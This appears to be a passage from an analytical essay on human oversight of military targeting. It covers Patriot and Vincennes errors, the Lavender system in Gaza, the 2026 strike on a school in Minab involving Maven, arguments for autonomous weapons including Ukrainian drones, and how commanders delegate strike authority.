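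On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that Patriot's computers had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a shot while watching to see whether the threat was real. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the officer misunderstood which decisions had been left to the machine, and nobody approved the shot or misjudged the aircraft.

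The two shootings are therefore different failures, although writers usually discuss them together. In the Tornado's case, people had a veto but accepted a wrong label. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who called a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system".

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including displays, software and operating procedures that did not suit the mission. It also pointed to the number of chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the radars millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could produce two shootings. By the Army's count, Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened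 the areas it was defending. Nine of its eleven engagements were therefore against enemy targets, a precision of 82%. The Army had configured Patriot for a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft, but in this war there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military intelligence tool that handles data about people rather than images of objects. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to give most of Gaza's residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

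The officers said that commanders had authorised wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it about 90% accurate. If the sample was representative, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that pace, one analyst could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

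A check of that kind would remove almost none of those 3,700. It removes women whom the software marked by mistake, but being male is very weak evidence that someone is a fighter. The officers mentioned men who had the same name as a militant or had inherited a militant's phone, and the check would catch neither. In the terms of the earlier launcher example, the approval multiplies the odds that the person is a fighter by barely more than one.

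The Israeli military denies most of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. According to the military, analysts had to examine each target independently, and every strike required its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm.

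Part of this disagreement is about words. The military could call a database that combines sources and ranks people a "tool", while a journalist could call it an "AI system". But how long analysts spent and what they looked at are questions of fact. Official procedure is weak evidence of what analysts did, because the officers complained that practice had departed from it. Six anonymous people also cannot establish what happened across a large army, and the 20 seconds may describe only the worst units or the busiest weeks.

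In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. It also found that the military had adopted flawed ways of finding targets and estimating civilian harm. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said that its forces followed the law. So far, the later reporting supports the first account's claim of loosened standards more than it supports the denial, but it doesn't show that a 20-second review was normal.

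If the officers are right, reviewers could have asked for more information, since the intelligence files existed, but they had neither the time nor any encouragement to do so. No official inquiry has published how many names reviewers rejected or how many of the people killed were on the list by mistake.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Staff had been phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. One father, whose two sons both died, told the Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that he was waiting for them at the front door when the first missile hit.

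The independent counts of the dead are close, and the true number is probably just under 160, most of them children. Airwars (2026), which tries to identify each victim by name, had recorded at least 157 people killed and at least 95 wounded by October. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including more than 120 children. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

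**How the school stayed on the list.** The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show new walls and separate entrances by 2016, a play area by 2017 and brightly painted walls by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. A letter from senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites press reports that staff reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

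Each entry in that database has an agency responsible for keeping it current. It is a bad sign that the Washington Post's sources were unsure which agency was responsible for this one. They thought it was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

**Machine output.** Planners entered the site into Maven under its old label, along with other candidates, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven thus passed on an error that people had made years before. No public evidence shows that image-recognition software classified the school as a military building.

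Another set of warnings may have been correct. CNN reported in July that the military's databases had flagged some Iranian target records as badly out of date, and that senior commanders had approved strikes on those targets anyway. Two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the records came from an old targeting database and the AI-based system that is due to replace it.

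This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Central Command staff were relying on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Both could be true if the warnings were in the databases but Maven's users did not see them, or if different people were involved. What happened matters for preventing another such strike, because redesigning the display to show warnings will not help if commanders read them and proceed.

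**Time, advice and authority.** Nobody choosing this target had to react to an approaching object, as the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries did. The United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades, but the order for an overwhelming opening assault put planners under time pressure. The assault hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and planners had added hundreds of locations to the list in the preceding weeks. Three people who know the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked. How long anyone spent on this target is not public.

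Many people could have been consulted. Albergotti reports that a reviewer who noticed something odd in the last day or two would normally have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone asked. Without that comparison, a reviewer with an outdated file would have had little reason to doubt it. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times attributed this to the staffing cuts and to a decision to keep the remaining specialists out of the planning. They could not say whether a specialist's review would have caught the error.

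A three-star commander usually approves targets of this kind, and sensitive ones can go higher. Who approved the school has not become public.

Central Command has said publicly that it used AI tools to sift data during the campaign. Several news organisations have established through unnamed officials that Maven was the main planning system and that the school's entry passed through it. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation have made the more serious allegation that some staff relied too heavily on Maven. Their involvement makes the allegation credible, but they have not released the evidence. Palantir replies that nothing shows its software was at fault.

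In March Albergotti reported that people were to blame and that the initial suspicion of AI had been mistaken. That account was right about where the error began, but the later leaks make it incomplete, because a tool can add to an error it did not cause. If Maven cut hours of list-making to minutes, planners had less opportunity to look at each entry. A site on a ranked screen of recommendations may also look more thoroughly checked than it is. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been measured for Minab. A former senior official told the Washington Post that the site was probably on a target list long before Maven, so it might have been hit without AI.

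Even the intended target is uncertain. Some sources described a naval facility. One told the Washington Post that analysts had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN's fact-finding mission found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, an old database entry cannot be the whole explanation, because someone also failed to verify a recent report about the commander.

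**The inquiries.** According to AP (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that it was responsible. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had pointed to an American strike. A third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for such a notable strike. They said leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when an assessment of this type contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said instead that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

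A general from outside Central Command conducted that investigation and delivered the findings in April. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

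In conclusions published on 17 September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because those who directed it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and recklessly went ahead. It found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Recklessness is a much harsher finding than a mistake caused by old data. The reported warnings about outdated records would support that finding if the commanders who approved this target saw them. The mission did not have the Pentagon's report, so it had to infer what the commanders knew.

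### Corrections, errors and the cases nobody hears about

Laid side by side, the cases do not divide neatly into good and bad human control.

| Case | Was the machine's output right? | What people did | Time to decide | Other evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | No | Rejected it | About 5 minutes | Ground radar, a few minutes later |
| Vincennes | Height and civilian-type code, yes; a stray military code misled the crew | Acted on a wrong reading of it | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Another ship's assessment, a flight timetable |
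| Patriot and the Tornado | No | Accepted it | About 1 minute | Very little |
| Lavender | Reportedly wrong for about 1 name in 10 | Reportedly accepted it after a brief check; the military denies this | Reportedly 20 seconds | Intelligence files |
| Minab | It repeated an old error, though databases reportedly warned that records were out of date | Approved the target | Not public, but the site had been on file for years | Satellite images, the analyst's note, the internet |

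In these five cases, only Petrov corrected a machine's error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed the machine, as did the Lavender reviewers if the officers' account is accurate. The Vincennes crew acted against correct data. At Minab, people may have made both mistakes, by trusting an old label and dismissing a valid warning about it.

Time alone does not explain who got it right. Petrov had about a minute more than Rogers, and the planners of the Minab strike had far more than either. In all four failures, the wrong answer matched what people already expected: an attack on the ship, a missile aimed at the battery, a militant on a list of militants, a naval building on a naval base. Petrov also acted on an expectation, that no war would begin with five missiles, but his happened to be correct. He is therefore a less reassuring example of human judgement than he usually appears,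 because the same mental habit that led him to the right answer contributed to the deaths of 290 people in the Gulf five years later.

The risk of waiting also differed. The crews in 1988 and 2003 believed they could die if they hesitated, and a rule requiring a second opinion might have been unworkable for them. At Minab, dropping one doubtful building from a list of more than 1,000 would have had very little effect on the operation. Extra review is easiest to justify for fixed targets like that building.

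All five cases are famous because something terrible happened or nearly did, so they are a poor sample of human decisions in combat. Histories leave out routine corrections, such as a reviewer deleting a mislabelled lorry. Even people who make dramatic corrections can be forgotten, and few readers could name the officers on duty at the headquarters of North American air defence in November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on live screens as a massive Soviet attack. They checked with the radar stations, found nothing and stood down.

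Famous failures also don't show how many errors reviewers caught. Suppose that one force's reviewers catch 195 of 200 wrong nominations, and another's catch 5 of 10. Each force then carries out five wrong strikes, so they look the same in the news, although the first depends heavily on its reviewers and the second has much better software. The cases can't show what would have happened with no human in the loop, either. Aegis in automatic mode might not have fired on the airliner, or might have shot it down sooner, depending on the criteria that officers had set. Outsiders would need records from ordinary days showing how many nominations reviewers saw, how many they rejected, and how often the reviewers were right. The Pentagon has published no such figures for the first day of the Iran war.

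## Speed, numbers and lost communications: the case for removing the human decision

Armed forces have several reasons to let machines strike without human approval. Air-defence crews, like the one that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. Staff can face more targets than they can review, drones can lose contact with their operators, and a rival may automate first. Each reason supports a different kind of autonomy.

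### Attacks that leave only seconds

Simple division gives the time a person has for each target:

Time per target = time available × number of people deciding separately ÷ number of targets

If 30 drones reach a base within a minute and one officer must approve every shot, the officer has 2 seconds per drone. Five officers dividing the work would have 10 seconds per drone, but they would also have to avoid firing at the same one.

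An officer can start deciding before the first drone arrives. Russia's Shahed attack drones fly at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so a radar that detects 30 of them 30 kilometres away gives ten minutes' warning, or 20 seconds per drone. The officer could also judge the whole group hostile in one decision and let software assign a weapon to each drone. In the terms of the US directive, that officer has selected a specific target group. But a missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, flying at 900 metres a second, would reach it in about 28 seconds. If several appear at once, the crew has no time to approve each shot separately.

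Navies and armies accepted this argument long ago, when they gave Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot automatic modes. Land mines are older still, and they show that a weapon meant for defense can be indiscriminate. Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, quotes a retired Air Force officer, Dean Korsak, who points out that a mine cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall.

Ukraine is automating its defence against Shahed drones. In Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation*, Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief says that people struggle to identify targets, rank them and choose weapons during a mass attack, and he wants algorithms to assign the interceptors. Software may also fly an interceptor better than a remote pilot can, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, because the pilot works over a delayed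 video link and cannot feel gusts of wind. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that the defence minister announced in June 2026 that an interceptor had destroyed a Shahed with 95% of the engagement automated. The decision to attack could be the remaining 5%, so the percentage is a poor measure of human control.

American commanders are under pressure to move faster too. In a memorandum signed in September 2026, Pete Hegseth told them to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. But ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo speeds up the approval of equipment and leaves the rules for using it unchanged.

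Defence against missiles is a poor precedent for attacks on people. An incoming missile has no crew, moves unlike almost anything civilian and is heading for the defenders, who know what will happen if they wait. The main danger to bystanders is falling debris or a stray round. Software that picks out a man on a street has none of these advantages. Even in air defence, these advantages disappear when crewed aircraft are in the same airspace, as the two Patriot shootdowns showed.

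The argument from speed therefore supports automatic fire at missiles and drones over a limited area while an attack lasts. A supervisor with 2 seconds per drone cannot judge each shot, but can still decide when to switch the automatic mode on and off and which part of the sky it covers.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

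| Case | Targets or decisions | Time available | One approver | Ten parallel teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the Iran campaign | 1,000 | 24 hours | 86 seconds each | 14 minutes each |
| The Army's goal | 1,000 | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds each | 36 seconds each |
| Drone attack on a base | 30 | 1 minute | 2 seconds each | 20 seconds each |

Planners had prepared much of the target list beforehand, so the figures for Iran show the pace of the strikes but not how long anyone spent on each target.

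The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 appears to come from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practise finding, approving and firing at targets. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. She does not define "performance", but her account suggests that it means the efficiency of targeting, because the corps' commander judged progress by that. The comparison sets an exercise with practice targets against a real war, and includes no figures for wrong targets or civilian deaths. It is good evidence that software can replace much copying and searching, but it does not show that 20 people can check as thoroughly as 2,000.

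Faster preparation also does not require faster approval. Suppose each of 1,000 targets needs three separate half-hour reviews, by an analyst, a civilian-harm specialist and a lawyer. The reviews would take 1,500 hours in total. To finish in 24 hours, the force would need 63 reviewers on duty at any time, or about 190 people in eight-hour shifts. This is less than a tenth of the staff in the 2003 comparison, so an army could keep most of Maven's staff savings and still review every target carefully.

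Extra reviewers, however, cannot shorten the wait for any one target. If preparing a target takes two hours and reviewing it takes 30 minutes, the whole process takes 150 minutes. Software that cuts preparation to 10 minutes reduces the total to 40. Review then accounts for three-quarters of the time, which helps explain why commanders come to see it as the obstacle. Cutting review to one minute as well would reduce the total to 11 minutes, though most of the time saved would still come from faster preparation.

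Whether those 29 minutes matter depends on the target. An older US Department of Defense targeting manual distinguishes deliberate targeting, which covers planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets of opportunity. A missile launcher that will drive away in 20 minutes is a target of opportunity, but an attack on a headquarters that has stood in the same place for ten years can wait half an hour. The attack on the school in Minab could also have waited that long.

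A large number of targets is thus a good reason to automate searching, sorting and routine cross-checks, but a weak reason to remove approval, because a commander with too few reviewers can find more reviewers or strike fewer targets that day. A small army that is losing soldiers has less choice. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units operate at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%. Ukraine first aims to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, which protects them while leaving the decision with them, but its ultimate objective is full autonomy.

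### Drones that lose their link

Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which jamming, hills or distance can break. This often happens near the target, where low-flying drones lose contact and the enemy has placed its jammers. A drone that needs a person's approval to strike cannot attack while the link is broken.

The common remedy for a lost link is last-mile targeting. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone keeps following it after the link fails. The Kyiv Independent reports that one Ukrainian maker claims its guidance module raised a brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. If the claim is right, the brigade needed one or two drones per hit instead of five. Because the pilot still chooses the target, such a drone would be semi-autonomous under US policy.

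In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a test of this technology in which seven companies' drones each had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. This is a low standard, since a drone that hits only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The ministry mentions no decoys or civilian vehicles in the test area. It reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, and maintains that a human still decides to strike.

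Last-mile guidance can still hit the wrong thing after a person has chosen the right target. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target.

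How much lost communications matter depends on how old the human decision is when the drone hits. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and little is likely to change in that time. If it flies 200 kilometres before looking for a target, the decision is at least two hours old, and the operator decided only to send the drone where enemy vehicles were likely to be. Lost communications are a strong argument for letting a drone finish an attack that a person has begun, but a much weaker one for letting it start an attack that nobody has chosen.

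There are also other ways to deal with a broken link. The First Azov Corps, a Ukrainian unit that strikes Russian supply routes up to 250 kilometres away, fits some of its drones with Starlink satellite terminals. One of its officers estimates that electronic warfare makes up only about 10% of Russia's effort to stop drones, alongside nets, interceptors and men with shotguns (Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). That estimate comes from one officer in one campaign, and an enemy with better jammers could make satellite links much less dependable. A designer can also program a drone to turn back or crash somewhere empty if it loses contact before anyone has selected a target. A long-range drone lost in a crash costs thousands of dollars, and in either case the enemy truck it might have hit can still deliver its supplies.

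### How autonomous Ukraine's strike drones are

The drones most relevant to this question are those Ukraine sends against trucks, fuel tankers and depots far behind the front. The best known is the Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*.

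The defence ministry says operators fly the drone to a designated square on the map, where onboard computers take over. The computers work out the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, look for military equipment, mark a valid target and steer the final dive. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) adds that the software uses shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys. Russian crews have responded by painting zebra stripes on their trucks.

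It is unclear from this account whether a person confirms the target before the dive. The Azov officer told Altman that the drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that a person usually takes the final decision. Later in the same answer, the officer said the unit's policy was to leave the decision exclusively to the operator. "Usually" allows for exceptions that this policy would rule out, and the most likely exception is a drone that has lost its link.

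Outside descriptions differ in the same way. A weapons expert at Janes, a defence intelligence company, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If no operator confirms the targets, the drones are autonomous weapons under the US definition. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, calls the homing semi-autonomous. Perennial Autonomy declined to explain the piloting system to reporters (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*). A source close to Perennial Autonomy said the company does not support fully autonomous target selection, but the source was discussing a smaller drone, the Bumblebee, whose operator chooses from targets the AI identifies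 (Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*).

All these accounts are consistent with a drone that can operate in either mode. The public evidence shows that Ukraine has drones able to select and attack targets on their own and that it uses AI targeting on a large scale, but not how many of the strikes lacked human approval.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in a test around mid-2024, ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human approval. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine's official position is that it fields no system able to select and engage targets without human involvement. The article also reports that Ukraine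 prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, but this cannot be literally true because the defence ministry is buying guidance modules for that stage.

Claims about Russian autonomy are no more certain. Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. An expert quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says that Russian operators still have to choose the target before the drone pursues it.

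Ukrainians who keep people in the decision often do so because the software makes mistakes. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that a system once classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not delegate such decisions, more for safety than for ethical reasons. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* similarly worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians. These objections weaken as the software improves. They are also weaker on a road used only by military traffic than in a town. Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its longest-range drones choose targets, because they fly over Russian cities.

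### Rivals who may automate first

A government that would prefer to keep people in the decision might still fear being the only one that does. In Schogol's article, Ross Coffman, a retired American general, says that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans. His example is a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically, which is closer to a land mine than to a drone that can tell a tank from a tractor. Competition with China was already the stated reason for Replicator, a Pentagon programme announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while outside experts expected faster data processing to reduce people to supervisors.

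An example with invented payoffs shows why this fear is hard to overcome. Suppose a country gains 2 if it alone automates, loses 3 if only its rival does, and loses 1 if both do, because their advantages cancel out and both have more accidents. If neither automates, both stay at 0. Each country does better by automating, whether its rival holds back (2 instead of 0) or automates too (−1 instead of −3). Both therefore automate and end up worse off than if neither had.

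The result depends on automation giving an advantage. If a force's autonomous drones are wasted on zebra-striped decoys or hit its own troops, it loses by automating first. The arms-race argument therefore supports automation only where speed, numbers or lost communications give automation a real military benefit. A rival's drones that attack without human approval are a good reason to build automatic defences against them, but a defender can shoot them down without giving up control of its own attacks.

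Bondar and Mande draw a more limited conclusion than many who use the argument. They want American forces to experiment with autonomy now, in training areas they control, because Russia learns from every engagement. Such experiments would also show where the software fails, without committing anyone to fielding it.

The most serious danger of a race may be escalation. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako warns of a battlefield "flash crash", like the sudden market falls that trading programs can cause by reacting to one another. If one side fields swarms that attack without approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defences, and an exchange could escalate before anyone has time to calm it. This mechanism is plausible, but Mako offers no military example of it.

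If 50 automated batteries along a tense border each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of firing at something harmless on the other side, the chance of at least one such shot during a 30-day crisis would be 78%, assuming the errors are independent. Reviewers who stopped nine in ten of these shots would cut that chance to 14%. If the other side's weapons also return fire automatically, one mistake could become a battle before either government knew about it. This risk is a strong reason not to automate weapons that fire across a border or at crewed aircraft, but a much weaker reason not to automate a gun that destroys missiles above its own base.

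### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon now uses two of these arguments in its planning. According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, a new chapter in the April 2026 targeting doctrine gives the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons US forces "may" have to adopt completely autonomous systems. The chapter also describes the expected intermediate step, in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

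The word "may" indicates that the chapter is predicting a possible need, and it does not approve any weapon. It is also unclear which actions AI would initiate, since "action" could cover both sending a drone to take a second look at a truck and firing at the truck.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting concludes that automation does not replace human thinking or communication. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Under the doctrine, AI would also check whether data from several sources agree, which would take up some of the time the software saves.

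In response to questions about this revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the public evidence about Maven. It is true of all American weapons only if "AI" excludes older automatic systems, because Phalanx selects and fires at targets by itself. The statement also describes the present, so it gives no assurance about the future, which the new chapter addresses. Under the doctrine, a commander who only monitored the system would still have to answer for a strike that AI had initiated.

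## How commanders hand decisions to machines in the field, and who answers for them

Officers have always delegated the authority to strike to lower ranks, within limits. A commander who lets software start a strike does much the same, and most of those limits have equivalents in the software's settings. The two kinds of delegation differ mainly when a situation falls outside the limits and when someone has to answer for a mistake.

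### Passing authority down to people

In US operations, the authority to fire reaches a crew through a series of delegations. The US Air Force's *AFDP 3-60 Targeting* gives the example of an air commander, whose operational authority comes from the joint force commander in charge of the whole operation. Each officer can pass on less authority than they hold, or keep the decision to fire on certain targets.

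Air-defence crews cannot ask their commander about every aircraft, so the commander sets a *weapons control status* in advance. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Suppose a radar shows 20 aircraft, and the crew has identified 8 as hostile and 9 as friendly. The crew may fire at 11 aircraft under weapons free but only 8 under weapons tight, because weapons tight excludes the three it has not identified.

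*Fire control orders* are separate and direct particular engagements, for example by telling a crew to engage or cease fire. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the air-defence commander may delegate authority over both tools to the tactical level.

### The threshold of 30 civilians

A strike expected to exceed a limit on civilian harm can still go ahead, but someone more senior must approve it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any planned air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air war, disclosed the rule that July, according to Dawn's *US used UN resolutions cover to attack Iraq*, which relays New York Times reporting. Human Rights Watch gives the same number in its investigation of the air war. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought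 it was worth killing up to 29 civilians to take out Saddam Hussein*, former Pentagon analyst Marc Garlasco puts the threshold one death lower, saying that 29 expected deaths were no problem but 30 meant going to Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush.

These accounts differ on whether an estimate of exactly 30 required the secretary's approval. Human Rights Watch also counts casualties, which can include the wounded, while Moseley counted deaths. They agree on the rest, and a written version from 2005 exists in *Annex E (Consolidated ROE) to 3-187 FRAGO 02, OPORD 02-005*, a set of rules of engagement for US-led forces in Baghdad. It required the secretary's approval when planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties. The annex cites a Central Command policy on estimating collateral damage dated 8 March 2003, twelve days before the invasion.

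The public rarely sees such rules, as the Cato Institute's *War Rules* points out, and this set became public only because WikiLeaks obtained it. It contains most of the ladder of approval:

| Situation | Who could approve the strike |
|---|---|
| Troops in contact with the enemy | The commander on the spot |
| Building, no civilian harm expected | A division commander, or a brigade commander using most of the brigade's own weapons |
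| Building, low civilian harm expected | The commander of the multinational corps in Iraq |
| High civilian harm expected | The defence secretary |
| High civilian harm expected, certain urgent targets, no time to reach the secretary | The head of Central Command, its director of operations, or the commander of all coalition forces in Iraq |

Senior commanders keep riskier targeting decisions for themselves but delegate them when time is short. The risk can be political as well as humanitarian. For example, only the head of Central Command could approve strikes on Iraqi infrastructure, even if planners expected no casualties. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) explains that the chief of the force needs to see and control the targeting process because a tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect.

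The 2005 definition of high harm also covered unlikely disasters. On a natural reading, a 10% chance of 30 casualties was enough to send a strike to the secretary. This makes sense if the purpose is to let senior officials decide on strikes whose outcomes they would have to explain.

Planners could return a decision to a lower-ranking commander by making the strike less dangerous. In the U.S. Department of State's *Coalition Targeting Procedures* (2003), the transcript of a wartime briefing, Major General Stanley McChrystal explained that a 2,000-pound bomb might have effects out to 600 feet, but a Hellfire missile only to 60 or 70. Using the missile shrinks the danger area by a factor of more than 70, so a strike that needed the secretary's approval might then need only a general's. The wish to avoid seeking higher approval can also tempt planners to shade an estimate from 31 to 29.

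It is less clear how often the threshold stopped a strike. Moseley said commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above it, and the journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted in Business Insider, called higher approval "pretty much pro forma". Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that during the later campaign against Islamic State he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian lives. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

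But a count of refusals leaves out the strikes that planners dropped or changed beforehand. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the 2003 planners had started with more than 11,000 aim points and discarded or modified many of them. Officials had 24 to 28 high-casualty targets left to brief to Bush, and US forces hit 20.

The Pentagon removed numerical limits from its doctrine in 2018, telling Defense Daily that they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, argued that lower limits lead to fewer civilian deaths. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, replied that the limit of zero, which applied to most targets for much of the Obama years, prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both effects are plausible, but neither man gave figures.

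A limit on expected civilian deaths also fails when the estimate is too low. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers hit a building in Mosul, and more than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon said the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were in the building, so no limit would have sent the decision to a higher commander.

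### Settings that delegate to a machine

The simplest way to delegate to a machine is to switch on an automatic mode. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains that C-RAM, a gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds, can work with a person taking part in each engagement, with a person supervising, or alone. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that people have made the targeting decision even when the gun works alone, because engineers programmed it with their judgement of what counts as a threat. This argument is persuasive for a mortar round in flight, which looks much the same everywhere, but less so for a truck, because the engineers could not know what it would be carrying.

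Other settings resemble the limits that officers place on human crews.

| Limit on a crew | Setting on a machine | What the setting can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Area of operations | Boundary on a digital map | Civilians who enter the area later |
| Expiry of an order | Timer | Events before the timer runs out |
| List of permitted targets | Types of object the software may attack | How people are using the object |
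| Positive identification | Confidence threshold | Everything except the label |
| Limit on civilian harm | Maximum in the software's estimate | People who do not appear in the data |

The confidence threshold covers only part of what the human rule required, though it can look stricter because it is a number. Under Annex E, troops needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military one. A score of 0.95 for "launcher" applies only to the type of object, and the launcher could be a wreck or belong to an ally.

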